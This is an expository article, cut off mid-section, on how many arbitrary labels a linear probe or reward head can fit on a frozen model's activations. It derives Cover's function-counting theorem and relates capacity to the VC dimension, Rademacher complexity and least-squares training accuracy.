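# How many arbitrary labels a linear probe or reward head can fit on a frozen model

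## Probes, reward heads and what is being counted

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, usually to find out what information that activity contains. A reward head has the same form, but it turns the internal activity into a single score, which a training procedure can use to favour some outputs over others. Each is a single list of numbers, called a weight vector, which a fitting procedure chooses using labelled examples. The procedure can fit even meaningless labels, and how many it can fit depends on the network, the examples and the kind of label.

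A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training sets by small corrections over many examples. It processes an input, such as a sentence, in a sequence of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list from one chosen layer is the input's *representation*, or *activation vector*, and d is its length. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train reward heads on Qwen3-VL, a family of models for images and text. The smallest model they use has a d of 2,048. A *frozen model* is a trained network whose weights stay fixed while something else is trained on its activations. N inputs therefore give N fixed points in a space of d dimensions, and training changes only the weight vector of the probe or reward head.

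Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed these probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers. A probe has its own trainable parameters but does not affect the model. They also point out that training a linear classifier in the usual way is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. If a probe fails to fit its labels after a long enough search, the cause is therefore the points and the labels.

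### One weight vector, two uses

Suppose that a layer had only three dimensions, and that a user has asked a chatbot how to reset a password. Three possible replies give three activation vectors:

| Reply | Activation vector h | Score with w = (2, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Click 'Forgot password' on the login page." | (1, 2, 0) | 4 |
| "Happy to help! Click 'Forgot password' on the login page." | (3, 1, 1) | 6 |
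| "Read the manual, genius." | (0, 1, 3) | −2 |

The score is the weighted sum w·h, calculated by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For the reply in the top row, that is 2×1 + 1×2 − 1×0 = 4.

With a threshold at zero, w works as a probe for rudeness. The probe labels "Read the manual, genius" rude because it scores below zero, and labels the other two replies polite. A reward head uses w without the threshold and compares scores. It ranks "Happy to help!", which scores 6, above the plain instruction, which scores 4, although the probe labels both polite.

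Reward heads usually learn from such comparisons. In the standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the probability that a judge prefers reply i to reply j is

$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where r is the score. A lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged. And because w·h_i − w·h_j equals w·(h_i − h_j), a preference between two replies is a label on a single point, the difference between their activation vectors. In the example that point is (2, −1, 1), and the head ranks the pair correctly if the point has a positive score. Any count of the labels a probe can fit therefore carries over to reward heads, with pairs in place of inputs, although pairs that share a reply are not independent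 of one another.

Many probes have a bias, an extra number that moves the threshold away from zero. Appending a constant 1 to every activation vector turns the bias into an ordinary weight, so including a bias increases d by one. In a comparison between replies, the bias cancels because it adds the same amount to each score.

Current work uses probes both to make predictions and to supply rewards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a probe on a frozen language model to predict whether an answer meets a grading criterion, then uses the predicted probability as the reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe's probability to screen generated tasks and its raw score to reward the model that generates them. The probe reads activations from a frozen reference model, so the generator cannot raise its reward by shifting those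 activations. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a model for making factually correct claims.

A count based on d alone applies to a reward head only if the model beneath it is frozen. *CRISP* (2026) computes its reward as a weighted sum plus a bias, but trains the whole network along with the head, so training can move the points to fit the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model and updates only the head, so the count applies.

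### Labellings of fixed points

A *dichotomy* is one way of labeling each of N inputs plus or minus. There are 2^N dichotomies, and *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) starts from the observation that a linear rule can produce only some of them. A dichotomy is *linearly separable* if some weight vector gives every plus input a positive score and every minus input a negative score.

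In two dimensions, the separable dichotomies can be counted by hand. The weight vector is an arrow from the origin, and a point is labelled plus when the arrow lies within 90 degrees of the point's direction from the origin. As the arrow turns through a full circle, each point's label changes twice, so four points produce eight changes. These changes divide the circle into eight arcs, each with a different labelling, so eight of the 16 dichotomies are separable. With two points, all four dichotomies are separable, and with ten points, 20 of 1,024 are.

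This assumes that no two of the points lie on the same line through the origin. If two of the four lay in the same direction, they would always get the same label, leaving only six dichotomies. The general form of this assumption is called *general position*. It requires every group of d or fewer points to be linearly independent, meaning that no point in the group is a weighted sum of the others. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. Text data can easily violate it. The simplest case is a repeated sentence, which produces identical activation vectors that no head can give opposite labels.

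*Rank* measures how many dimensions the inputs occupy. If the N activation vectors are the rows of a table H with d columns, the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows, so it cannot exceed N or d. When the rank equals N, the equations Hw = y have an exact solution for every list y of plus and minus ones, so every dichotomy is separable. Any d points in general position meet this condition. When the rank r is less than d, the activations vary along only r independent directions, and a head with d weights can fit no more labelings than a head with r weights.

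How many labels a head can fit depends on the labels as well as the points. *Random labels* come from a coin flip for each input, regardless of its content. *Structured labels* depend on the input, such as whether a reply is rude or polite, or are shared by whole groups of similar inputs. If some plane through the origin separates every polite reply from every rude one, a head can fit all the labels exactly, whether there are ten or a million. There is no general limit on how many structured labels a head can fit, so the mathematics of capacity starts with random ones.

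### Three meanings of "how many"

A behaviour here is any property or preference that somebody wants to read off. "How many behaviours a readout can learn" can refer to three different counts.

The count can mean the number of inputs that one head can label arbitrarily. As inputs with random labels are added, eventually no weight vector reproduces all the labels. The *capacity* is the number of inputs at which a head can separate half of all possible two-class labelings. For points in general position it is 2d, where d is the number of weights, so a head with two weights has a capacity of four points. The large-number approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* also gives one half at two points per dimension. A head with 2,048 weights thus has a capacity of 4,096 random labels. It can fit any labels on the first 2,048 inputs because those inputs are linearly independent, but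 beyond that, success depends on the labels.

One can instead fix the inputs and count how many different labellings a head can produce. For ten points in the plane, there are 20. The head can produce any of them, but only one at a time, because each labelling requires different weights. As the number of inputs N grows, the count keeps rising, but its share of all 2^N possible labellings shrinks towards zero.

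Finally, the question can be about behaviours that one representation serves at the same time, each through a head of its own. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a clear case. They take sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and train separate probes for the subject, the verb and the object. In the language models they study, all three probes read the same activation vector, the one at the full stop, and all three reach high accuracy. (A probe that picks a word from a list has one weight vector per word, so each of these is really a bundle of heads.)

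Any number of heads can be trained on the same frozen model. The heads share no weights and the model does not change, so adding a head leaves the others as they were and requires storing d more numbers. Each head can fit only the linearly separable dichotomies of these inputs, and these are the same for every head.

If ten behaviours each have 500 randomly labelled inputs, in general position in 2,048 dimensions, ten separate heads will fit all the labels, because each head has fewer inputs than dimensions. A single head would almost certainly fail to fit all 5,000.

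### Fitting and generalising

*Training accuracy* is the share of labels that a head gets right on the examples it learned from. *Held-out accuracy* is the same share on examples that were not used in the fitting. Capacity concerns only training accuracy, and it determines how much evidence a high training score provides. If the head could perfectly fit every possible labeling of the training examples, a perfect fit is no evidence about the model.

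Sample sizes in practice often fall in that range. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses 560 of 800 labelled examples to train a probe to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one. In a layer with at least 560 dimensions, a linear probe can separate 560 points in general position under every possible labelling, so a perfect training score would not show that the probe had learned the distinction. The paper instead reports accuracy on the remaining 240 examples, which is 99% for one base model and about 90% for another. With coin-flip labels, the expected accuracy on those 240 would be 50%, however well the probe fitted the training examples.

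Learning theory has a formal version of this point, which Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use as their starting point. Give a fixed set of inputs coin-flip labels, pick the classifier in some class that gets the most of them right, and note its training accuracy. Repeat this for every possible outcome of the coin flips and call the average accuracy A. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is then

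$$R = 2A - 1.$$

A complexity of 1 means that every labelling fits, and a complexity near 0 means that even the best classifier barely beats guessing. A standard theorem bounds the error on new data by the sum of the training error, this complexity and a term for sample size. If the training error is 0 and the complexity is 1, the bound is at least 100%, so it rules out no error rate. This is the case for the probe with 560 examples. Its 99% accuracy on held-out problems therefore had to come from structure in the labels that the activations reflected, and the theorem has no term for that.

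Becker and colleagues measure the quantity experimentally by giving every training image an additional random label and training one extra layer to predict that label from the network's features. On a vision network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the layer eventually got about 70% of the random labels right. Each label has many possible values, so the layer needs many weight vectors, and the 70% figure does not translate into labels per dimension for a single head.

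Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe become meaningless once it can fit random labels. Some early layers of the image model they studied produce a few million numbers per picture, more than ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, so Alain and Bengio kept only a fixed random subset of those numbers.

Probes can fit their training data without generalising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 small non-linear probes, which are more flexible than linear ones. Of these, 591 fitted their training data well, with the right answer among the top ten guesses at least 95% of the time. On held-out data, 426 of those 591 scored below 50% on the same measure. Some of the test sets were small, so individual results are uncertain, but nearly three quarters of the good fits would have been false positives if judged by training scores alone. A common precaution is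 to train the same kind of probe on a control task with matched random labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Good held-out accuracy also has limits as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fed 300 film-review sentences to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted sentiment from its activations better than chance. One plausible reason is that a random network scrambles the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up on them. In that case the probe has found information that was already in the input, and a comparison with an untrained copy is needed to show that training contributed anything. Even in a trained model, high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, not whether the model relies on it, as Barez, Wu and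 colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A reward head can also fail even when it has far more training data than it could memorize. Li and colleagues trained one version of their reward head to score an image's own caption above another image's, and it reached 99% training accuracy. Their standard recipe uses about 22,000 pairs, more than five times the 4,096 random labels that 2,048 weights can be expected to fit, so memorization is a poor explanation of that accuracy. The head had learned a real regularity, but it did worse than the untrained baseline on a benchmark for reward models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the head using caption length and style as a shortcut.

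## Random labels on points in general position

For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of linearly separable dichotomies is exactly

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The symbol in brackets is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1, which is zero when k is larger than N−1. The formula does not depend on the positions of the points. The figure of two labels per dimension follows from this function-counting theorem, which Thomas Cover published in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965).

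The count is also the number of regions into which N planes through the origin divide a space. According to Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Steiner proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli extended it to any number of dimensions. Wendel used it in 1962 to find the probability that N random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere, and Winder applied it to linearly separable labellings before Cover did.

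### Adding one point

The proof starts from N points, with their C(N,d) separable dichotomies, and adds a new point x. The head has no bias for now.

Many weight vectors produce each existing dichotomy. They form a single connected region, because if w and w′ both give every old point the right sign, so does any weighted average of the two. Each weight vector in the region also gives the new point x a score. The dichotomy extends to N+1 points in two ways if some of these scores are positive and some negative, and in only one way if they all have the same sign.

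A dichotomy of the old points extends to x in two ways exactly when some weight vector produces it while giving x a score of zero. Suppose first that w and w′ both produce the dichotomy, but x has a positive score under w and a negative score under w′. As the weights move in a straight line from w to w′, the old points keep their labels and the score of x passes through zero. Conversely, suppose that w produces the dichotomy and gives x a score of zero. The old points all have non-zero scores, so a small enough change in w leaves their signs the same. Adding a small multiple of x to w makes the score of x positive, and subtracting it makes the score negative.

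We can count these dichotomies by projecting the old points. The weight vectors that score x at zero are those perpendicular to x, which form a space of d−1 dimensions. With such a weight vector, the part of an old point that lies along x adds nothing to its score, so we can replace each old point with its projection, the part perpendicular to x. This leaves N points in d−1 dimensions. The projections are also in general position. If some d−1 of them were linearly dependent, the corresponding original points and x would be d dependent points, which the assumption rules out. The projections therefore have C(N,d−1) separable dichotomies.

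Of the C(N,d) old dichotomies, C(N,d−1) extend in two ways and the rest in one, so

$$C(N+1,d) = \big[C(N,d) - C(N,d-1)\big] + 2\,C(N,d-1) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

The circle from the two-dimensional example gives a quick check. Two opposite directions of the weight vector are perpendicular to a fifth point. Each cuts one of the eight arcs in two, so the count rises from eight to ten.

### From the recurrence to the formula

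The recurrence needs starting values. A single point can take either label, so C(1,d) = 2 whenever there is at least one dimension. With no dimensions there are no weights and nothing is separable, so C(N,0) = 0. The rest follows by addition:

| N | All dichotomies | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
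| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 |
| 7 | 128 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one. For example, the 14 in the row for four points is 8 + 6.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) derives the closed formula from the table by counting paths. Each path runs from the entry for N points and d dimensions to the top row in N−1 steps, and each step goes either straight up or up and one column to the left. A path with k leftward steps ends in column d−k, and the number of such paths is the number of ways to choose which k of the N−1 steps go left. Each path contributes 2 if it ends in a column with at least one dimension, and 0 otherwise. Adding the contributions for k from 0 to d−1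 gives the formula.

### A bias and four points in a plane

A bias counts as one more dimension, so a head with a bias can produce C(N,d+1) dichotomies of N points in d dimensions. For this count, the vectors must be in general position after a constant 1 is appended to each. In a plane, this means that no two points coincide and no three lie on one line.

Four points in a plane are the smallest interesting case. The count is

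$$C(4,3) = 2\left[\binom{3}{0}+\binom{3}{1}+\binom{3}{2}\right] = 2\,(1+3+3) = 14,$$

so two of the 16 dichotomies are out of reach. For the corners of a square, all 14 are easy to list. Two give every corner the same label. Eight single out one corner, since there are four corners and two choices of sign. Four split the square into two halves, left and right or top and bottom, again with two choices of sign.

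The remaining two give the same label to diagonally opposite corners and different labels to neighbours. One of them is XOR, short for "exclusive or", the rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The other is its negation. Place the corners at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). For any weights and any bias, the scores satisfy

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1).$$

XOR needs both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. Its negation needs the reverse, which is also impossible.

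If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the count is still 14, but a different pair of labelings is impossible. The inner point is a weighted average of the outer three, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores. When the outer three share a label, the inner point must have it too. More generally, any d+1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and in general position that relation is unique up to scaling and all its coefficients are non-zero. The labeling that matches the signs of the coefficients is impossible, and so is its opposite. These are the only two impossible labelings, since C(d+1,d) equals 2^(d+1) − 2.

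When the points are not in general position, the count falls. If three of the four points lie on a line and the fourth does not, 12 dichotomies are separable, and if all four lie on a line, only eight are. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to determine in such cases. The formula still gives a maximum. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states the version with a bias: any m points in n dimensions have at most

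$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

separable dichotomies. A frozen model can therefore arrange its activation vectors so badly that a head fits fewer random labellings than Cover's formula allows, but no arrangement lets the head fit more.

### Features that a fixed function computes

In 1964, Cover also considered the case where a fixed function computes the points from the inputs, as a frozen model does. A fixed set of d measurement functions turns each pattern into d numbers, and a linear threshold unit classifies the resulting vector. The same theorem applies, except that these vectors, rather than the original patterns, must be in general position.

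XOR shows what such a function can do. Give the head the product of the two coordinates as an additional input, so that each corner has the features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The score

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

is +½ at (1,0) and (0,1) and −½ at the other two corners. With four features and four points in general position, all 16 dichotomies are separable. Back in the original plane, the boundary where the score equals zero is a curve.

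Cover used this to count separations by curved surfaces. For a family of curves in the plane, d is the number of adjustable coefficients, and the capacity is twice that:

| Boundary in the plane | Features of a point | d | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 4 points |
| Any line | 1, x₁, x₂ | 3 | 6 points |
| Circle or line | 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² + x₂² | 4 | 8 points |
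| Conic section, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola | 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂² | 6 | 12 points |

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) also states that when a network's features are in general position, the number of separable labellings depends only on the number of points and the number of features. A frozen model may have billions of weights, but they add nothing to the capacity of a head that reads 2,048 activations. The frozen weights do determine which labellings are separable, as the product feature did for XOR.

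Exact constraints on the head reduce d. If the separating surface must pass through k given points, Cover's count becomes C(N,d−k), provided that the k points are linearly independent and the others stay in general position when projected. A reward head with 2,048 weights that must score 48 neutral replies at exactly zero would have a capacity of 4,000 other labels instead of 4,096.

### Why the answer is two per dimension

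Dividing the count by 2^N gives the chance that coin-flip labels are separable:

$$\frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is also the chance that N−1 flips of a fair coin give at most d−1 heads. The binomial coefficient in the sum is the number of sequences, out of 2^(N−1), with exactly k heads.

The recurrence explains the connection with coins. Writing f(N,d) for the separable share and dividing the recurrence by 2^(N+1) gives

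$$f(N+1,d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(N,d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(N,d-1).$$

Adding one random label has the same effect on the chance of a fit as flipping a coin and removing one dimension if it lands heads. Two labels therefore remove one dimension on average, so d dimensions are enough to fit about 2d labels.

When N ≤ d, there are at most d−1 flips, so the chance of at most d−1 heads is 1. When N = 2d, there are 2d−1 flips, an odd number, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at most d−1 times. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance is exactly one half for every d. In the table above, these halves are 2 of 4, 8 of 16, 32 of 64 and 128 of 256.

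Cover also considered randomly labelled points that arrive one at a time. The number that have arrived when the labels are last separable has the same distribution as the number of fair coin flips needed to get d heads. Its mean and median are both 2d, which confirmed a conjecture by Koford and agreed with experiments by Koford and Brown. Its standard deviation is √(2d), so the uncertainty grows much more slowly than the capacity. In algebraic terms, a set of 2d random linear inequalities in d unknowns has a solution half the time.

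For large N, the separable share is close to Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

$$\alpha = \frac{2d-N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A head with 4,096 weights, a common width for language models of moderate size, has a capacity of 8,192 labels. The drop around that point is steep:

| Randomly labelled inputs N | Inputs per dimension | Chance that some head fits all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 100%, exactly |
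| 8,028 | 1.96 | about 97% |
| 8,192 | 2.00 | 50%, exactly |
| 8,356 | 2.04 | about 3.6% |

Changing the number of inputs by 2% from capacity moves the chance of fitting a random labelling from one half to nearly one or nearly zero. At 10% below capacity, fewer than one labelling in 10^16 fails, and at 10% above it, fewer than one in 10^16 succeeds. The change is more gradual with five dimensions, where the capacity is ten points but the chance is 77% for eight points and 27% for twelve. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit for very large d as a step function, which is why the capacity alone can summarise the curve.

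The theorem establishes only that a separating weight vector exists. Cover cites the perceptron convergence theorem, which guarantees that the standard training procedure for a simple linear unit will find such a vector in a finite number of steps whenever there is one. A probe that stops training early or penalizes large weights may miss a fit that exists, so the number of random labels it fits can fall below 2d.

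The fit may also be very fragile. Two activation vectors can be nearly identical and still be in general position, so the count includes dichotomies that give them opposite labels. Only a narrow range of weight vectors can separate two such points, and a small disturbance to the activations would flip one of the labels. Elizabeth Gardner's later formula gives the capacity when every point must be on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin.

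### Capacity and the VC dimension

Learning theorists often measure a classifier by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way for at least one arrangement of the points. For a linear head this is d, or d+1 with a bias. Without a bias, any d points in general position allow all 2^d labellings, but no set of d+1 points allows all 2^(d+1), because d+1 vectors in d dimensions always satisfy a linear relation, and the signs of its coefficients give a labelling that no weight vector can produce.

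The VC dimension is about half the capacity, because it requires the head to fit every labelling, while capacity requires it to fit only half of them. In 4,096 dimensions, someone who can choose the labels can find a labelling of 4,097 inputs that the head cannot fit. If the inputs are in general position, however, only two of the 2^4,097 labellings fail, and coin flips will practically never produce one of them. Even with 6,144 inputs, one and a half times the VC dimension, fewer than one labelling in 10^148 fails. The relevant limit is therefore 2d when an experimenter assigns labels at random, and the VC dimension when a guarantee has to hold for any labels.

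Beyond the VC dimension, the number of achievable labellings grows far more slowly than the number of possible ones. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* states that a classifier with VC dimension v can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{N}{i} \le \left(\frac{eN}{v}\right)^{v} \qquad (N \ge v)$$

labellings of N points, where e is about 2.718. The lemma holds for any kind of classifier, so for a linear head it is slightly looser than Cover's count. With v = d, the sum exceeds C(N,d) by exactly the number of ways to choose d items out of N−1. For four points and three weights, the lemma allows 15 labellings and the true number is 14.

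For fixed d, the bound grows as a power of N, whereas the number of possible labellings doubles with each new input. With 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 inputs, there are 2^40,960 possible labellings. The lemma allows fewer than 2^19,516 of them, and Cover's formula gives about 2^19,200. With ten times as many inputs, the lemma's limit rises to about 2^33,123, while the number of possible labellings rises to 2^409,600.

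This slow growth also limits imperfect fits, which Cover's theorem does not address. Past capacity, a head can still get well over half of its random labels right. If the points are in general position, a head with 2,048 weights trained on 22,000 preference pairs, about the number in the standard recipe of Li and colleagues, can almost certainly fit the first 3,900 random labels perfectly. It will also get about half of the others right by chance, for a training accuracy of about 59%. The best weight vector would do better.

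With coin-flip labels, the head could not get close to the 99% that one of their heads reached. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can perfectly separate fewer than 2^9,970 labellings of 22,000 pairs. Any labelling it fits to 99% differs from one of these in at most 220 labels, and there are fewer than 2^1,778 ways to choose which labels differ. Multiplying gives fewer than 2^11,748 labellings that the head can fit to 99%, out of 2^22,000 possible. The chance that it could fit coin-flip labels to 99% is therefore less than one in 2^10,000, wherever the points lie, so memorization cannot explain a score of 99% on that many pairs.

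### Two bits per weight

David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), in its chapter on the capacity of a single neuron, treats a linear classifier as a memory. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of N inputs, and the sender wants to transmit N random bits. The sender uses the bits as labels, trains a classifier to fit them, and sends only the weights. The receiver runs the inputs through the classifier and reads off the labels. If N is slightly below 2d and d is large, the classifier can almost always fit every label, so d weights can carry nearly 2d bits. For 4,096 weights, that is nearly 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte.

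Counting the separable labellings gives the same figure. At N = 2d, half of the 2^(2d) labellings are separable, so specifying one of these 2^(2d−1) labellings takes 2d−1 bits, or just under two bits per weight. Each separable labelling corresponds to one region of weight space, and together the regions fill the space. A weight vector pointing in a random direction therefore produces a given separable labelling with an average probability of one in 2^(2d−1).

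Two bits per weight is a limit on arbitrary labels. With 40,960 inputs and 4,096 weights, there are roughly 2^19,200 separable labellings, so specifying one takes about 4.7 bits per weight. A sender could use these labellings as a code by agreeing in advance on which message each one stands for. The code is needed because almost no set of 40,960 random bits is itself a separable labelling.

The theorem treats weights as real numbers with unlimited precision, so the figure also doesn't measure how much storage a weight takes up in a computer. A weight in a common 16-bit format takes up eight times as much storage as the random labels it can account for. Very coarse weights do reduce the capacity. If every weight must be +1 or −1, there are only 2^d different heads, which can produce at most 2^d labellings, so such a head can store at most one bit per weight.

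## Random labels on the features of real networks

The activation vectors of a real network differ from randomly drawn points. Similar sentences produce similar vectors, the activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a group of inputs may occupy only a small part of the space. Cover's limit of two labels per dimension still holds despite most of this structure, provided that the head can use weights of any size and only has to get the labels right. The limit falls, sometimes drastically, when the head must also get the labels right after small changes in the activations, when training penalises large weights, or when some group of inputs spans too few dimensions.

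### Coin-flip labels on images

Theorists often assume Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) tested how far results for such inputs carry over to real data. The researchers used four public image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), greyscale photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and a reduced ImageNet with 100,000 images. They used a fixed function to turn each image into d features, assigned labels by coin flip, and trained a linear classifier to fit those labels.

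For three of the collections, the fixed function multiplied the pixels by a matrix of random numbers and applied a simple non-linear function to each result, as one layer of an untrained neural network would. For the clothing pictures, it was a wavelet scattering transform, a series of engineered filters whose output changes little when an image shifts or rotates. These experiments therefore used real images but not learned features.

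The results depend on the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. The squared loss for an input is half the squared difference between its score and its label of +1 or −1. To bring this loss to zero on N inputs, the head must solve N equations with d weights, which is generally possible only up to N = d. The hinge loss for an input is zero once its score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Any separating weight vector can be scaled up to meet this condition, so the loss can reach zero up to about N = 2d. Between d and 2d inputs, a head can typically get every label right but cannot make every score equal its label. If the features have rank r, r replaces d in both thresholds.

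Gerace and colleagues plotted the training loss against N/d, and the curves for real images were indistinguishable from those for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance (how much each feature varies and how the features vary together). When the penalty on large weights was almost zero, the curve for Gaussian inputs with independent features of equal variance fitted all the data.

The covariance doesn't affect how many labels a head can fit, because the weights can compensate for it. Suppose one activation varies a thousandth as much as the others. A head can multiply the corresponding weight by a thousand and produce the same scores as if all the activations varied equally. More generally, any invertible linear transformation of the activations leaves the set of separable dichotomies unchanged. A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence, because the low-variance activation needs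 a large weight.

The proofs cover less than the experiments. They concern Gaussian mixtures, in which each input comes from one of several normally distributed clouds, and they hold in the limit where N and d grow in proportion:

| Setting, with random labels | Result | Proved for |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, vanishing penalty | The loss is ½(1 − d/N) once N exceeds d | Any mixture of Gaussian clouds |
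| Usual convex losses, vanishing penalty | The loss does not depend on the covariance | Clouds that share one full-rank covariance, if the best weight vector is unique |
| Usual convex losses, fixed penalty | The loss is that of a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance | Clouds that share one covariance |
| Smallest possible number of wrong labels | The number is the same as for Gaussian inputs | Conjecture only |

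The match on real images has been observed but not proved. The proofs also assume that the centres of the clouds are close to the origin compared with the spread of the points, and clusters in a language model's activations may not meet that condition.

The requirement that the clouds share a covariance is a real restriction. Gerace and colleagues built a mixture of two clouds with very different covariances in 900 dimensions, and its hinge loss departed slightly from the single-cloud prediction. They also saw very small departures when they used raw pixels without a feature map. In raw CIFAR-10, aeroplane pictures have a visibly different correlation pattern from car and truck pictures. After random features or scattering, the patterns of the three classes look much more alike, which may explain why the theory fits so well.

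In these experiments, a standard hinge-loss solver struggled to converge when the penalty was nearly zero, so the team switched to a slower, general-purpose optimiser. Someone measuring capacity with an off-the-shelf probe could mistake the solver's failure to converge for a limit of the representation.

### The training accuracy of a least-squares probe

For the squared loss, the same result follows from linear algebra for any distribution of points, including the activations of a trained language model.

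Let H be the matrix whose N rows are the activation vectors, and let r be its rank. As the weight vector w varies, the scores Hw range over an r-dimensional space. Least squares gives the point in that space closest to the label vector y. This point is the projection ŷ = Py, where P is an N × N matrix that depends only on the activations.

The list y has squared length N because it consists of plus and minus ones. With coin-flip labels, each perpendicular direction captures a squared length of 1 on average, so the projection onto r directions captures r. The remaining N − r is error, and the average loss per input is

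$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right).$$

The captured length also varies little from one set of coin flips to another. Its standard deviation is at most √(2r), which is about 91 for 4,096 dimensions.

The training accuracy takes one more step. The score of input i is a weighted sum of all the labels, including its own:

$$\hat y_i = P_{ii}\,y_i + \sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}\,y_j .$$

Statisticians call P_ii the *leverage* of input i. It measures how strongly an input's own label pulls on its score, and it lies between 0 and 1. Write h for its average, which is r/N, or d/N when the features have full rank. (This h is a number, not the activation vector that the letter stood for earlier.)

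Suppose that every input has the same leverage h. The input's own label pushes the score by h in the correct direction. The other labels are independent coin flips, so they add noise with mean zero. Because P is a projection, applying it twice is the same as applying it once, and this implies that the squares of the entries in each row add up to h. Removing the input's own entry leaves a noise variance of h − h² = h(1−h). If no single label dominates, the noise is approximately normal, and the score has the correct sign with probability

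$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The equations of Gerace and colleagues for Gaussian inputs lead to the same expression.

| Inputs per dimension, N/d | N for 4,096 weights | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6,144 | about 92% |
| 2 | 8,192 | about 84% |
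| 4 | 16,384 | about 72% |
| 10 | 40,960 | about 63% |
| 100 | 409,600 | about 54% |

At N = 2d, half of the time there is a head that gets every label right, but the least-squares probe gets only 84% of the labels right. Least squares minimizes the squared differences between the scores and their targets of +1 or −1, so it penalizes even an input that scores 3 on the correct side. It can misclassify an input near the boundary if that reduces the total error on other inputs by more.

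Beyond capacity, training accuracy on random labels falls slowly. Its excess over 50% is roughly 0.4√(d/N), so halving the excess takes about four times as many examples. A probe with 4,096 weights that reaches 72% on 16,384 training examples has therefore done no better than it would on random labels. For the reward head with 2,048 weights and 22,000 preference pairs, the formula gives about 63%, up from the earlier estimate of 59%.

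Real inputs differ in leverage. An unusual sentence may be the only one that varies in some direction, which gives it leverage close to 1. If a sentence appears k times, each copy has leverage of at most 1/k. These differences lower the accuracy because the curve above flattens as h grows. If half the inputs have leverage 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5, as at N = 2d, but the accuracy is about 81% instead of 84%. The formula is therefore approximate for text, but the average loss of ½(1 − r/N) is exact.

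### Labels with a margin

Elizabeth Gardner's theory of 1988 excludes the fragile fits that Cover's count includes, because it requires every input to stay clear of the boundary. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, states the condition as

$$\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)}{\lVert w\rVert}\ \ge\ \kappa ,$$

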